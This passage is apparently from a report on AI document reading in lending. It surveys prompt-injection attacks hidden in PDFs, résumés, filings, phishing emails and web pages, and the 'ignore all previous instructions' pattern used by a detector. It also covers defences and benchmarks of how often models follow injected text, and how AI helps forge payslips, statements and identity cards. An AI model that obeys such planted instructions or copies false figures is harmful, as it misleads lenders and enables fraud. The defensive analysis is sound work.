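Newer models can also be confused. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) altered only the strokes of a repeated "confidential" watermark on 1,285 document pages. Qwen2.5-VL then got 96.81% of the questions it had answered correctly on clean pages wrong, and InternVL2.5 got 71.93% wrong. With an ordinary watermark, the figures were only 4% and 9%. Human volunteers could still read nearly all the altered pages. The attacker again had access to the inside of the model and couldn't choose the wrong answers, so a misread salary is more likely to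 delay a loan than to get it approved.

An outsider has much less information to work with. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who could see only the text that the model DeepSeek-OCR returned for each image. In a small pilot, this attacker failed to make the model produce text of the attacker's choosing. Loan applicants typically see only the lender's decision, which reveals even less. But if a lender uses a freely downloadable model, an attacker who finds out which one can practise on a private copy with full access.

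### Injected documents outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, there is no known public report of prompt injection in a loan application to a real lender. FinBox, which sells lending software, gives a hypothetical example in which a hidden line in a genuine bank statement triggers a payout.

Like loan applicants, job applicants submit documents about themselves for software to judge, and some have hidden text in them for years. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from a recruitment company and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for hidden text. In a manual check, about 86% of the flags were correct. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained planted facts, such as extra skills, instead of commands. Some dated from 2019, before most employers could have used language models, and were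 probably aimed at software that searched for keywords. The researchers didn't measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job.

Explicit commands have turned up outside lending. A litigant in New York used white 3-point type to tell any AI system reading a court filing to side with him, and the judge revoked his right to file electronically (SC Media, *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection*, 2026). The security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Another security company, Zscaler, found websites that used hidden text to try to make AI agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

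Some attacks on lenders may have gone unnoticed. If hidden text in a payslip raises an applicant's recorded income and the borrower repays, the lender has no reason to check the payslip again. If the borrower defaults, an investigator who reads only the visible text will see the correct salary and may blame the software for the error.

Applicants also have reasons not to hide instructions in their documents. They rarely know whether a lender uses a language model, or whether that model reads the text layer or a picture of the page. A convincing forged payslip, unlike a hidden instruction, can deceive a person as well as software. An applicant can also say that a wrong figure on a form was a mistake, but would struggle to explain a false salary in invisible type.

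## Defending document readers against hidden instructions

Software that extracts text from a PDF discards most of the information about colour, size and position that would reveal hidden words. A lender should therefore check for hidden text before extraction.

### Comparing the text layer with the page

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, presents a free tool of the same name that compares the text software extracts from a document with the text a person would see. It handles a PDF in five steps:

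1. It prepares the file so that the extraction includes text on switched-off layers and beyond the page edge.
2. It divides the text into blocks and searches each one for passages that resemble any of ten suspicious phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. A small language model judges the resemblance by meaning, so the wording can differ.
3. For each block with a suspicious passage, it makes a picture of the smallest area of the page that contains the block and reads the picture with OCR.
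4. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR text.
5. If the suspicious passage includes any of the missing words, it reports a hidden instruction.

The comparison in step 4 doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the text. Murray made 26 test documents that hid instructions in nine ways, including white type, tiny type and a font whose letters were all blank, and PhantomLint caught every one. OCR can be too sensitive for this comparison because it can read off-white text on a white page that a person would miss, so the tool blurs faint areas before running OCR on them.

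PhantomLint raised three alarms, all false, on 3,257 papers from a machine learning conference, a false alarm rate of 0.092%. On a 2021 laptop, it took an average of 68 seconds per paper, and 44 seconds per document on a second set of mostly shorter documents. At 44 seconds per file, a lender that receives 5,000 files a day would need about 61 hours of computing for each day's files, or three such laptops running day and night. If loan documents caused false alarms at the same rate as the conference papers, the lender's staff would see about five a day.

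PhantomLint also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that had them, most of which were CVs and research papers. This result is weaker than it sounds because Murray found most of the documents by searching Google for phrases very like those on the tool's own list, so documents with unusual wording were unlikely to be in the test.

The default list is also a poor fit for lending because its phrases concern paper reviews and job candidates. A lender could add phrases about verified income or approved loans, but the tool would still miss a planted fact such as "Gross pay £5,000". Step 2 would ignore it because it doesn't resemble a command, so the tool would never compare it with the page. Most of the hidden text in the résumé study was of this kind.

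A lender could skip step 2 and compare every block, but then every word that OCR misread could raise an alarm, and the low false alarm rate would no longer apply. Comparing only the few figures that affect the decision would be more practical. If the extractor returns £5,000 where OCR reads £3,500, a member of staff looks at the page. The comparison should use the output of the lender's own extractor, because Liu and Ming found that different tools extract different text from the same PDF.

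### Training a detector on the file's structure

Thienpreecha and Subramanian used their CrackedPDFs benchmark to test a detector that learns from examples. It looks at both the words in the extracted text and signs in the drawing commands, such as the amount of white, tiny or off-page text. On 2,919 test files, it missed 2 of the 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (4.0%).

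Detectors given only half of this information did much worse. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier given only the extracted text, found 25% of the injected files. Another text-only detector scored perfectly, but it had learned to recognise markers that the benchmark's own software put around the hidden text. A real attacker would have no reason to include those markers.

A 4% false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If one file in 100 contained a hidden instruction, 10,000 files would produce about 100 correct alarms and 396 false ones. If only one file in 1,000 contained one, about one alarm in 41 would be correct.

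The false-alarm rate at a real lender could be much lower or higher than 4%. Half of the harmless test files were decoys, made from the same originals as the injected files. The detector was 95.9% accurate on the decoys and injected files together, which implies that nearly all the false alarms were on decoys. But honest applicants also submit files with odd features, such as scans with invisible text laid over each page to make it searchable. A detector that relies on signs of invisible text might flag these files, while comparing that text with the visible page would usually clear them because the words match.

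The detector also struggled with some attacks that were missing from its training data. When the researchers left out attacks that hide a message as an acrostic, the detector rated the injected file as more suspicious than its decoy only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The benchmark has only artificial one-page PDFs, with no scans, and it doesn't test attackers who adjust their files to evade the detector.

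### Giving the model only what a person can see

A lender can remove hidden text, rather than try to detect it, by giving the model only a picture of each page or text that OCR has read from the picture. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes something similar for public agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. The agency's software would first record a digital fingerprint of the original file, then strip out everything invisible, take a second fingerprint of the cleaned version and keep a report of anything suspicious.

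The report would help lenders because silent removal destroys evidence of attempted fraud. The two fingerprints would also help them settle disputes over whether the model read the file the applicant submitted. Bicakci doesn't measure how well the cleaning works.

None of these methods stops instructions visible on the page. The 30 words that fooled the retailer's model were in ordinary type, and an instruction in a one-cent payment appears on a genuine bank statement. To deal with these, the lender has to examine the meaning of the text.

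### Filtering instructions out of the text

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained to edit documents before the main model reads them. This filter receives the lender's request and the document's text, then writes the text out again without any instructions that don't belong there.

The researchers started with 19,000 ordinary tasks, each with a request $u$ and some data $x$. They inserted a request from an unrelated task into the data to make a corrupted version $x'$, then trained the filter to recover the original by minimising

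$$L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(x\mid u,x')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the filter's weights, and the loss is small when the filter is likely to reproduce the original data exactly. The training data also included uncorrupted examples so that the filter would learn to leave harmless text alone. The filter needs the request as input because genuine documents also contain instructions. A payslip may include an instruction to keep it for tax purposes, and a filter that deleted every instruction would damage many genuine files.

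Because the filter rewrites the whole text, it can also add material. Early versions sometimes deleted an injection and then added a plausible but invented continuation. The team reduced this problem by training on examples that broke off abruptly. A lender could also add a simple program that rejects the filtered text if it contains any word or figure missing from the original.

For structured data, Wang and colleagues ran the filter on each value separately and then reassembled the record. This would suit bank statements, since a lender could clean each payment's description without altering the date or amount.

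They tested several defences on a GPT-4o agent that used tools to carry out tasks. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a harmful action. The table shows the success rates of the two strongest attacks.

| Defence | Instruction posing as an important message | Instruction with details such as the user's name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| PromptGuard | 25.9% | 35.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 21.8% | 18.9% |
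| Choosing tools before reading the data | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Asking GPT-4.1 to find injections, then deleting them | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| DataFilter | 0.2% | 0.0% |

DataFilter reduced the main model's performance on ordinary tasks by only about one percentage point. The researchers left out attacks in which software automatically searches for effective wording, and they acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break every existing defence.

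The filter would protect a lender less than the table suggests, because it screens for instructions. A false salary is the kind of relevant data it has learned to keep. It might also have kept the retailer's 30 words, which were statements rather than commands.

### How well current models resist

Developers also train the main models to ignore instructions in data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, which chose them from public competitions because they worked on many models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own prompt-injection figures from August. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)* lists results from May for the document section of LivePI, a smaller test.

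| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 24–53% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.9–3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LivePI documents | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | LivePI documents | 12% |
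| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI documents | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | LivePI documents | 34% |
| GLM-5 | LivePI documents | 50% |

Only LivePI reports a separate figure for documents. Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer. The indirect attacks that OpenAI studied can arrive through uploaded files, but its averages combine all its test environments. LivePI's figures are for older models and are based on only 50 cases, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

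Gray Swan's benchmark also measures a different harm from the one that most concerns a lender. Its attacks try to make a model leak data, destroy files or send money. A model could refuse all these commands and still copy a false salary from white text, just as commercial services copied the planted claims in Liu and Ming's experiment.

A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks generally does worse against an attacker who adapts to it. Gray Swan also trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. It succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 scenarios. When Anthropic added software that scans incoming data for injected instructions, these figures fell to 2.1% and 18 scenarios. As Anthropic points out, real attackers rarely know the target so well or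 get so many attempts. A loan applicant may get only one or two, though a broker gets more.

A smaller model can be harder to attack than a more capable one. Without any scanning, the same program succeeded in only 7 of the 40 scenarios against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The software around a model can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. A lender that builds its own document reader on another company's model should find out which safeguards come with the model and test the whole system on payslips and bank statements.

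### Limiting what a successful injection can do

A lender that processes thousands of files should expect some injections to work, so it also needs a system in which a fooled model can do little harm.

The first step is to take tools away from the document reader. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent that chose its tools before seeing any outside data was much safer, although some attacks still worked, probably because they misused a tool that the task required. A document reader needs no tools, so its limits can be stricter. It should receive one applicant's files and return some facts, with no way to send messages, open other records or change an account.

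The lender should also restrict the form of the answer. A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or an amount of money. For a payslip, the reader might return these:

| Field | What the lender's software accepts |
|---|---|
| Employer | A name that matches an entry in a company register |
| Pay date | A date in the last three months |
| Gross monthly pay | A number from 0 to 50,000 |
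| Position of each value | A page number and coordinates |

Software rejects any output from the document reader that falls outside a fixed set of fields. The fields don't include one for comments or for whether the income is verified, so the reader has no place to put an instruction to approve the applicant. The employer's name is free text, however, and could carry an instruction to another language model, such as one that drafts letters to customers, so it needs to be checked against a register. Payment descriptions carry the same risk. The reader can instead pass on only a category for each payment, chosen from a fixed list such as salary, rent or gambling.

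Ordinary software then multiplies monthly pay by twelve, applies the lender's cap on loan size and sends the figures to the credit model. Text in a document cannot change these rules, which are the same for every applicant.

Some lenders will still want an AI assistant that can take actions, such as requesting a missing document. That assistant should receive only the checked fields, never the document's text. The lender can also place separate checks on the data that enters a model and on the actions it tries to take, as Anthropic does in some products, so that an attacker has to get past both.

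Finally, a person should approve any step that moves money. This protection weakens if staff have to approve too many requests. Penligent, a security company, cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding tool approved 93% of permission requests. A lender should therefore ask for approval only when it matters, such as before a payout or a change to the account that will receive it. The approver should also see the original page beside the extracted figure.

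Typed fields work well for a salaried employee with ordinary payslips, but not for a letter that explains a career break or for the accounts of a small business. Wang and colleagues note that such designs are much less useful when the data's content is supposed to affect what the system does next. The lender would have to send these cases to an underwriter, who takes longer and costs more.

### Rebuilding the mock bank

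Snyk's mock bank had few of these protections, and a passage in white type was enough to change a customer's rating. Suppose the bank rebuilds the system. When a statement arrives, software compares the text layer with the page and sends any file with hidden text to an employee. A language model without tools then reads the pages and returns the opening balance, the closing balance, and the date, amount, category and position of each transaction. Ordinary software divides spending by income and rates the customer poor if the result is above 90%, fair from 70% to 90%, and excellent below 70%.

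For example, a customer might start the month with £1,200, receive a salary of £2,000, spend £1,900 and end with £1,300. Spending is 95% of income, so the rating is poor. If an instruction gets past the first check and makes the model report the salary as £5,000, the ratio falls to 38% and the rating rises to excellent.

Two simple checks could catch this. Because the model has to give the position of each value, software can read that spot again with OCR, which can't follow instructions, and will find £2,000. The attacker might get around this check by making the model point to a place where "5,000" does appear, perhaps in a payment description. But the transactions also have to account for the change in the balance:

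$$\text{closing balance} = \text{opening balance} + \text{money in} - \text{money out}$$

With the false salary, the calculated closing balance is 1,200 + 5,000 − 1,900 = £4,300, but the statement shows £1,300. To hide the difference, the instruction would also have to make the model misreport a balance or another transaction, and each extra false figure would have to pass the OCR check too.

| Attack | Result in the rebuilt system |
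|---|---|
| Hidden order to give the top rating | Fails, because the model doesn't give ratings |
| Hidden reference from the bank's manager | Fails, because no field accepts references |
| Order to send out another customer's file | Fails, because the model has no other files and can't send anything |
| Instruction to misreport the salary | Usually fails the OCR or balance check |
| Instruction to count a friend's payment as salary | Can succeed |
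| Forged statement with consistent false figures | Can succeed |

The first three attacks fail even if the bank misses the hidden text and the model follows it completely. This protection works however cleverly the text is worded, and the bank can keep it after replacing the model.

The friend's payment is harder to stop because every number is correct. If a friend pays in £3,000 with a description that makes the model categorise it as salary, the amount passes the OCR check and the balances add up. Software can look for similar payments from the same sender in earlier months, but a friend who planned ahead could have made those too.

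A forged bank statement can deceive the model without any hidden instructions. If the page shows a salary of £5,000 and the forger has adjusted the balances to match, the model reads the page correctly and passes on a false number in a valid field. To detect the forgery, the lender would have to find other signs of it or check the figure with the employer or the bank that holds the account.

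## How AI is used to forge loan documents

Forgers altered payslips and bank statements with photocopiers and image-editing software long before generative AI. AI mainly reduces the skill and time a forgery takes. In Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026), Karin Verspoor, a computing dean at RMIT University, says that editing a PDF convincingly used to require specialist software or design skills. Many people who might have considered forging a document weren't able to.

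### Four kinds of forgery

| Kind | What AI makes | What stays genuine | Traces it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | A whole page, from a written description | Nothing | No text layer, a generator's watermark, unnaturally even texture, sums that don't add up |
| Altered image | A new figure, name or face in a real scan or photograph | Most of the picture | Smudged small print and patterns, sometimes far from the edit |
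| Edited PDF | New characters in a file from a real bank or employer | The issuer's fonts, logo and layout | Signs of a later save, a broken digital signature, totals that disagree |
| Invented applicant | A matching set of documents and photographs | Often nothing | Little in any single file, but no outside record of the person or employer |

Garbled lettering used to reveal that a page was AI-generated. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed image generators available up to October 2026 and found that developers now advertise legible text in many languages and page layouts that resemble documents. These are the developers' own claims, and accuracy still varies with the script, font size and layout. Bank statements are hard to generate because they have dozens of rows of small digits, and every balance has to follow from the one before.

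Some companies' generators also attach a signed record of how the file was made, or hide a watermark in the pixels. Either one on a payslip is strong evidence that it is fake, but their absence means little, because ordinary file conversion can remove the signed record and some generators never add one. The missing text layer is also weak evidence of forgery, since honest applicants photograph paper statements too.

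When a forger alters part of a real image, an AI editor redraws the area to blend with its surroundings, so it may not leave the pasted edges that investigators once looked for. But the editor may damage the rest of the picture. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that models changed textures across a whole card when asked to replace only the portrait. They smoothed away background patterns and made tiny lettering unreadable, even when the edit was restricted to one area. Newer generators let users correct such flaws over several rounds of conversation, so Wu and colleagues recommend testing whole sequences of edits instead of single requests.

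### Why an edited PDF looks right

An AI agent that can work with files may now be able to forge a payslip by editing the original PDF, which once required knowledge of the format. Changing a loan applicant's monthly pay from £3,500 to £5,000 in the PDF's drawing commands alters only a few characters. The logo, column spacing and fonts remain as the employer's payroll software produced them, whereas a generated image has to imitate them.

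An edited PDF can still contain evidence of the change. It may have a later modification date or the name of a program that the employer doesn't use, and some programs leave the earlier version inside the file when they save a new one. If the bank or employer signed the PDF digitally, any edit to the signed content invalidates the signature. Honest applicants also leave some of these signs when they merge several statements into one file, so a lender can't treat every re-saved PDF as a forgery.

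A false salary also has to match other numbers. At current UK tax rates, and ignoring pension contributions, Marsh's take-home pay would rise from about £2,810 a month to about £3,780. Her payslips would need new figures for tax and for the year to date, and her three months of bank statements would need larger salary deposits and a closing balance about £2,900 higher. Forgers working by hand often miss one of these figures. Software can recalculate all of them, so correct arithmetic is weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be.

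There is no known public data on how well AI agents edit loan documents or how many applicants use them. The case for taking this kind of forgery seriously is based on how PDFs work and what agents can do with other files.

### Matching documents for an invented person

Lenders compare an applicant's documents because forged documents tend to contradict one another. Suppose 95% of honest applicants submit documents that agree on employer, salary and address, but only 40% of people who forge documents by hand do. An honest applicant is then more than twice as likely as a forger to submit a consistent set. If AI raises the forgers' figure to 95%, checking for consistency no longer helps lenders tell the two groups apart.

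According to Wu and colleagues, one commercial image generator accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five people looking the same across many pictures. A fraudster could use it to show an invented applicant on an identity card, in a selfie and outside a workplace. Because the pictures would all come from the same references, their consistency would be poor evidence that the applicant exists.

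Lenders can expose a package of forged loan documents by checking it against outside sources. An invented applicant has no tax record or former colleagues, and the employer may not appear in a company register. Checking credit history is less reliable, because a US gang charged in 2013 had built good histories for thousands of invented people without generative AI.

### Identity cards

Identity cards use materials and printing methods that are meant to be hard to copy, such as laser-engraved portraits, lettering too small to read without magnification, and ink that changes colour as the card tilts. Vinogradov asked whether widely available image generators could reproduce these features.

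He first asked them to draw cards from written descriptions. Many results had nonsense text or misshapen hands holding the card, and several models put bears on Californian driving licences. He then tried harder cases, in which the forger already has a clean template or a real card. He asked ten models to place a template in a realistic photograph, and others to replace a portrait or add text. The models reproduced the layout and colours well, but portraits that should have looked engraved resembled grey digital photographs, and fine security patterns turned into smooth shading.

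Vinogradov concluded that people may overestimate the risk that AI-made identity cards would pass a forensic examination. But he judged a selection of examples by eye, gave no success rates and didn't submit the images to any lender's identity check. He also warned that blur, glare or low resolution can hide the details that give a forgery away. A lender that accepts poor photographs, or checks only a card's general appearance, could pass images that an expert would reject.

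The generators have also changed since his tests. In April 2026, two Chinese news outlets tried replacing portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents through conversational editing. Wu and colleagues cite these tests as a sign of the risk, but they didn't measure how reliably the edits worked or whether the edited images would pass a check.

Criminals may not need AI to generate an entire fake document. Vinogradov examined public samples from two underground sellers of fake identity images, one of which advertised that it used neural networks. Both seemed to rely mainly on templates based on real documents, with new names and faces added. One seller's files contained traces of ordinary image-editing software. According to news reports, images from the other seller passed identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies, so a fake can succeed without good AI-generated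 engraving.

His doubts apply much less to payslips and bank statements, which have no holograms or engraved portraits, and many of which never exist on paper. The forger has to match only the fonts, spacing and numbers, and an edited PDF keeps the original fonts and spacing.

### Fake video in a selfie check

Marsh's lender compared her passport photograph with a short video of her face. An impostor can try to defeat this check by holding a screen up to the camera, or by replacing the camera's feed with a video made elsewhere. Face-swapping software can place another person's face over the impostor's as the impostor moves. The fake can then blink or turn its head on request, which a recording can't do.

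A screen held up to a camera may leave glare, visible pixels or an unnaturally flat face. Replacing the camera feed with a fake video avoids these signs because no screen is filmed, but the video may still flicker where the false face meets the hair or when a hand passes in front of it. Wu and colleagues suggest combining a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is present, with confirmation from the device that it hasn't been tampered with.

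Checking that an applicant's face matches their identity document doesn't catch a forger who uses the same generated face on the card and in the video, because the two will match closely.

Vinogradov cites a September 2025 circular from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, that describes real cases of people using deepfakes or manipulated identity documents to get through customer checks. He doesn't say how many cases there were or what share involved loans. Fake video is most useful to someone applying in a stolen or invented name. A borrower who is only exaggerating their salary can pass the selfie check with their own face, and much of the suspected fraud in Australia was about income.

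### The Australian home loan cases

In August 2025, reports emerged that a group known as the Penthouse Syndicate had allegedly defrauded National Australia Bank (NAB) of about A$150 million. According to Information Age, its alleged members included bank lenders, brokers and estate agents who used inside knowledge to get loans for luxury homes and other purposes.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest home lender, was already reviewing its loans and stepped up the review after the news about NAB. A whistleblower had reportedly contacted the bank in February 2025. Two whistleblowers accused a broker and a lender in CBA's private bank of forging income statements. On 27 February 2026, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that CBA had alerted police and regulators to roughly A$1 billion in suspect home loans.

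That figure is the value of the loans, not the bank's loss. Walsh (2026) points out in *Why Commonwealth Bank’s $1 billion suspected loan fraud should change how we* that borrowers were reportedly repaying the loans and that the bank could sell the homes if they stopped. The suspect loans made up only about 0.16% of CBA's A$634 billion in Australian home lending.

MPA's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud* reported that some of the documents were AI-generated, according to the newspaper's sources. Neither the bank nor the authorities explained what AI was used for. Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a security company, told Information Age that this could be the first case of this size in which AI-generated documents were a main method, but he found the reliance on insiders more striking. He was commenting on press reports and had not seen the files.

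Australian Treasury officials were more cautious. In a March briefing, later published in *FOI 4410* (2026), they wrote that the only known signs of AI in the CBA matter came from media commentary. Industry contacts had told the officials that they were still mostly seeing forgeries made by "traditional" methods. The officials called this advice anecdotal and expected investigators to learn more, so it doesn't rule out AI. Still, a well-publicised claim about AI had little official support several weeks after it appeared.

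By then, CBA had reportedly referred two brokers and some accountants to the police (Brownlee, 2026, *Involvement of accountants in $1bn home loan fraud 'concerning', says Senator O'Neill*). In June, NAB also referred several parties to the authorities (Brownlee, 2026, *NAB investigation reveals involvement of accountants in major loan fraud*).

Meanwhile, public warnings about AI grew stronger. In a May open letter, Simone Constant, a commissioner at Australia's corporate regulator, told financial firms that AI-related fraud was "here now", according to PYMNTS's *AI Cracked the Mortgage Verification System*. *'Win-win': quick fix to stamp out AI-fuelled loan fraud* (Shteyman, 2026) reports that in July the head of the banks' lobby group told a Senate committee that AI made fake payslips "frighteningly easy to produce". He was arguing for banks to have access to tax records, and the article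 reports no figures from him.

### Operation Claw and the later charges

In August, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, announced the results of Operation Claw, a joint analysis of data from ten major banks. The analysis found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans, mostly for properties in Sydney. In its statement, AUSTRAC described inflated incomes, false employment, fabricated businesses and falsified documents, but did not mention AI. The same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared in many applications at different banks.

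Press reports gave a much larger total of at least A$4 billion across the five biggest banks, probably because the two figures cover different things. According to MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud*, the hundreds of millions came from an analysis of 2,000 customers linked to 20 brokers, accountants and other referrers, while the A$4 billion was the banks' wider exposure. AUSTRAC had also received about 1,800 reports of suspicious activity connected with the investigation. These reports record suspicions, and several can concern the same people, so 1,800 isn't a count of forged applications.

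Some of the methods AUSTRAC described don't require a forged file. A shell company (one with no real business) could issue a payslip and pay a "salary" into the applicant's account. The payslip would then come from the employer it names and the bank statement would be genuine, but the job would be false. This fraud doesn't need an AI generator, and a search for signs of editing would find nothing.

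The police investigation into the Penthouse Syndicate has continued separately, and by March nobody had publicly linked the group to CBA's suspect loans. In September, police charged three employees of an accounting firm in western Sydney, bringing total arrests to 33. Police alleged that the group had defrauded banks of A$600 million and used stolen personal information to apply for loans, according to Xinhua's *Accountants charged over major fraud scheme targeting Australian banks* (2026). By late November, police had charged 35 people. Police accused the latest two of using falsified financial records to get home loans, according to Tchetchenian's *Alleged mortgage fraud network faces fresh criminal charges* (2026).

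No charge is publicly known to depend on the use of AI. Prosecutors have to prove deception, and they can do this without establishing which software made a document, so the charges don't show whether AI was involved.

The banks' chief executives gave little further detail to a parliamentary committee in November. CBA's Matt Comyn said that technology was "increasingly playing a role" in fraud (Ell, 2026, *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate*). ANZ's Nuno Matos acknowledged that sophisticated document manipulation had got past his bank's controls. He also said that the bank often can't tell whether the broker, the customer or somebody else faked a document (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Matos claims 'majority' of mortgage fraud stems from broker channel*).

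Matos said that most of the fraud ANZ found had come through brokers. Brokers arranged 81.6% of new Australian home loans in the June quarter, so about four-fifths of the fraud would come through them even if their applications were no riskier than others.

### The survey of AI use on loan documents

In October 2026, 18% of respondents to an Australian survey said they had used AI to create or alter home loan documents. The research platform OurTop10 commissioned the survey and publicised the result, and the polling company PureProfile questioned 1,018 people online. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports that 10% said they had used AI on bank statements, 9% on employment documents, 6% on payslips or other proof of income, and 3% on a rival lender's rate offer. Respondents could choose more than one type of document.

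Information Age points out that the survey didn't separate honest uses from dishonest ones. A self-employed applicant who asked a chatbot to tidy up a truthful letter about her work could answer yes, and so could someone who invented a salary. The 18% is therefore not a fraud rate, although news reports presented it under headlines about faked documents. The 10% is more worrying because creating or altering a bank statement is harder to explain innocently, but even that figure could include people who had AI convert a statement to another format or add up their spending in a new table.

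It is also unclear whom the survey represents. Martin describes the sample as nationally representative, while Information Age describes the respondents as borrowers. Borrowers differ greatly from the general population, because many Australians have never applied for a home loan, and most adults probably haven't applied for one since capable AI tools became widely available.

The results by age add to the doubt. The reported rates were 56% for Gen Z, which Information Age defines as people aged 14 to 29, and 36% for those aged 30 to 45. Suppose each group made up a fifth of the sample. Together they would contribute

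$$0.2\times 56\% + 0.2\times 36\% = 18.4\%$$

This already exceeds the 18% reported for everyone, before counting anyone over 45. In a nationally representative sample of adults, both groups would probably be larger than a fifth, widening the mismatch. The 56% and 36% may be shares of the people who said yes, not rates within each age group, which would leave 8% of the AI users for everyone older. Or the age figures may cover only recent loan applicants. Without the survey's original tables, a lender shouldn't use these figures to judge young applicants.

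People were also dishonest in loan applications long before these tools existed. In a UBS survey from years before ChatGPT, about a third of Australian borrowers said their mortgage applications weren't completely truthful, according to SBS's *One-third of Australians don't tell the whole truth on mortgage applications*. AI may make it easier for such people to support a false figure with a document. But the two surveys used different questions, so comparing 18% with a third doesn't show whether fraud has risen or fallen.

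### Official warnings and vendors' figures

Neither the United States nor Britain has a known official count of loan documents forged with AI. The closest American evidence is an alert that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, sent to financial institutions in November 2024. FinCEN said the institutions had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often altered or generated identity documents. Those reports covered many kinds of fraud, and FinCEN gave no rate for loans.

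Companies that sell fraud checks publish more precise numbers, but these mostly measure something other than AI-forged loan documents. Martin's *AI-fuelled first‑party fraud surges as lenders fight $1.5bn battle* reports that the credit bureau Equifax estimated Australian lenders stopped more than A$1.5 billion in fraudulent credit applications in 2025. Equifax partly blamed easy-to-use AI tools, but the total covers fraudulent applications of every kind, however the applicants produced their documents. It also measures attempts rather than losses, because lenders stopped the applications before paying out.

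MPA's *Lenders stop $1.5bn in suspected fraud attempts* reports that Equifax recorded an 11.1% rise in credit-related fraud. Over a similar period, mortgage enquiries rose 12.3% and demand for unsecured credit rose 6%, so much of the increase in fraud could reflect an increase in applications. Reported identity takeovers fell by 16.6%, which is some evidence that deepfakes aren't overwhelming identity checks, though successful impersonations may go unreported.

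In a survey published before the Australian cases became public, FICO (2025), which sells credit scores and fraud software, found that 29% of respondents considered it acceptable or routine to inflate income on a mortgage application. Among Gen Z, the figure was 52%. These figures don't measure how many people inflate their income, and the question wasn't about AI.

Wu and colleagues discuss a widely quoted figure from Entrust, which sells identity checks. Digital forgeries made up 57.46% of the document fraud that the company detected between September 2023 and August 2024. The digital category includes files that people edited with ordinary software, so the figure doesn't measure how many forgeries were made with AI. The percentage also depends on how well Entrust detected each kind of forgery. If its customers received equal numbers of digital and other forgeries, and its checks caught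 60% of the digital ones and 45% of the others, digital forgeries would make up 57% of the detected cases.

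## Detecting forged documents from the file

A lender that suspects forgery can examine the file or check with the bank or employer named on it. Examining the file is quicker and needs nobody else's cooperation. It often starts with a person reading the page.

### What experienced reviewers noticed

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave AI-edited documents to three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. The team started with 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms, that 12 banks, employers and other institutions had issued to the first author. AI agents replaced the author's name, address and account numbers with those of three invented applicants, but left every amount, date and balance unchanged.

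Each reviewer checked one applicant's package without any warning about forgery. They returned 132 judgements, marking 115 files as clear, 15 as suspicious and two as lacking information. The researchers compared each concern with the genuine original. Reviewers cited something that the editing had changed in only 14 judgements (10.6%). In all 14, they had noticed a mismatched identifier, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement, and not the appearance of the edit.

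Reviewers reported cropped-looking transactions or uneven-looking backgrounds in seven savings statements, but the genuine statements looked the same. Those seven count among the 14 only because the reviewer also noticed a mismatched account number. Reviewers suspected three other files because of details that were real, including an empty brokerage account.

| Where the identifiers disagreed | Files judged | Judgements that cited an edit |
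|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| Nowhere | 31 | 0 |

The mismatches arose by accident during editing, and the team noticed them and left them in. A forger who used one false account number throughout would remove the clues the reviewers found. The reviewers might then have found other clues, but the team didn't test a fully consistent package.

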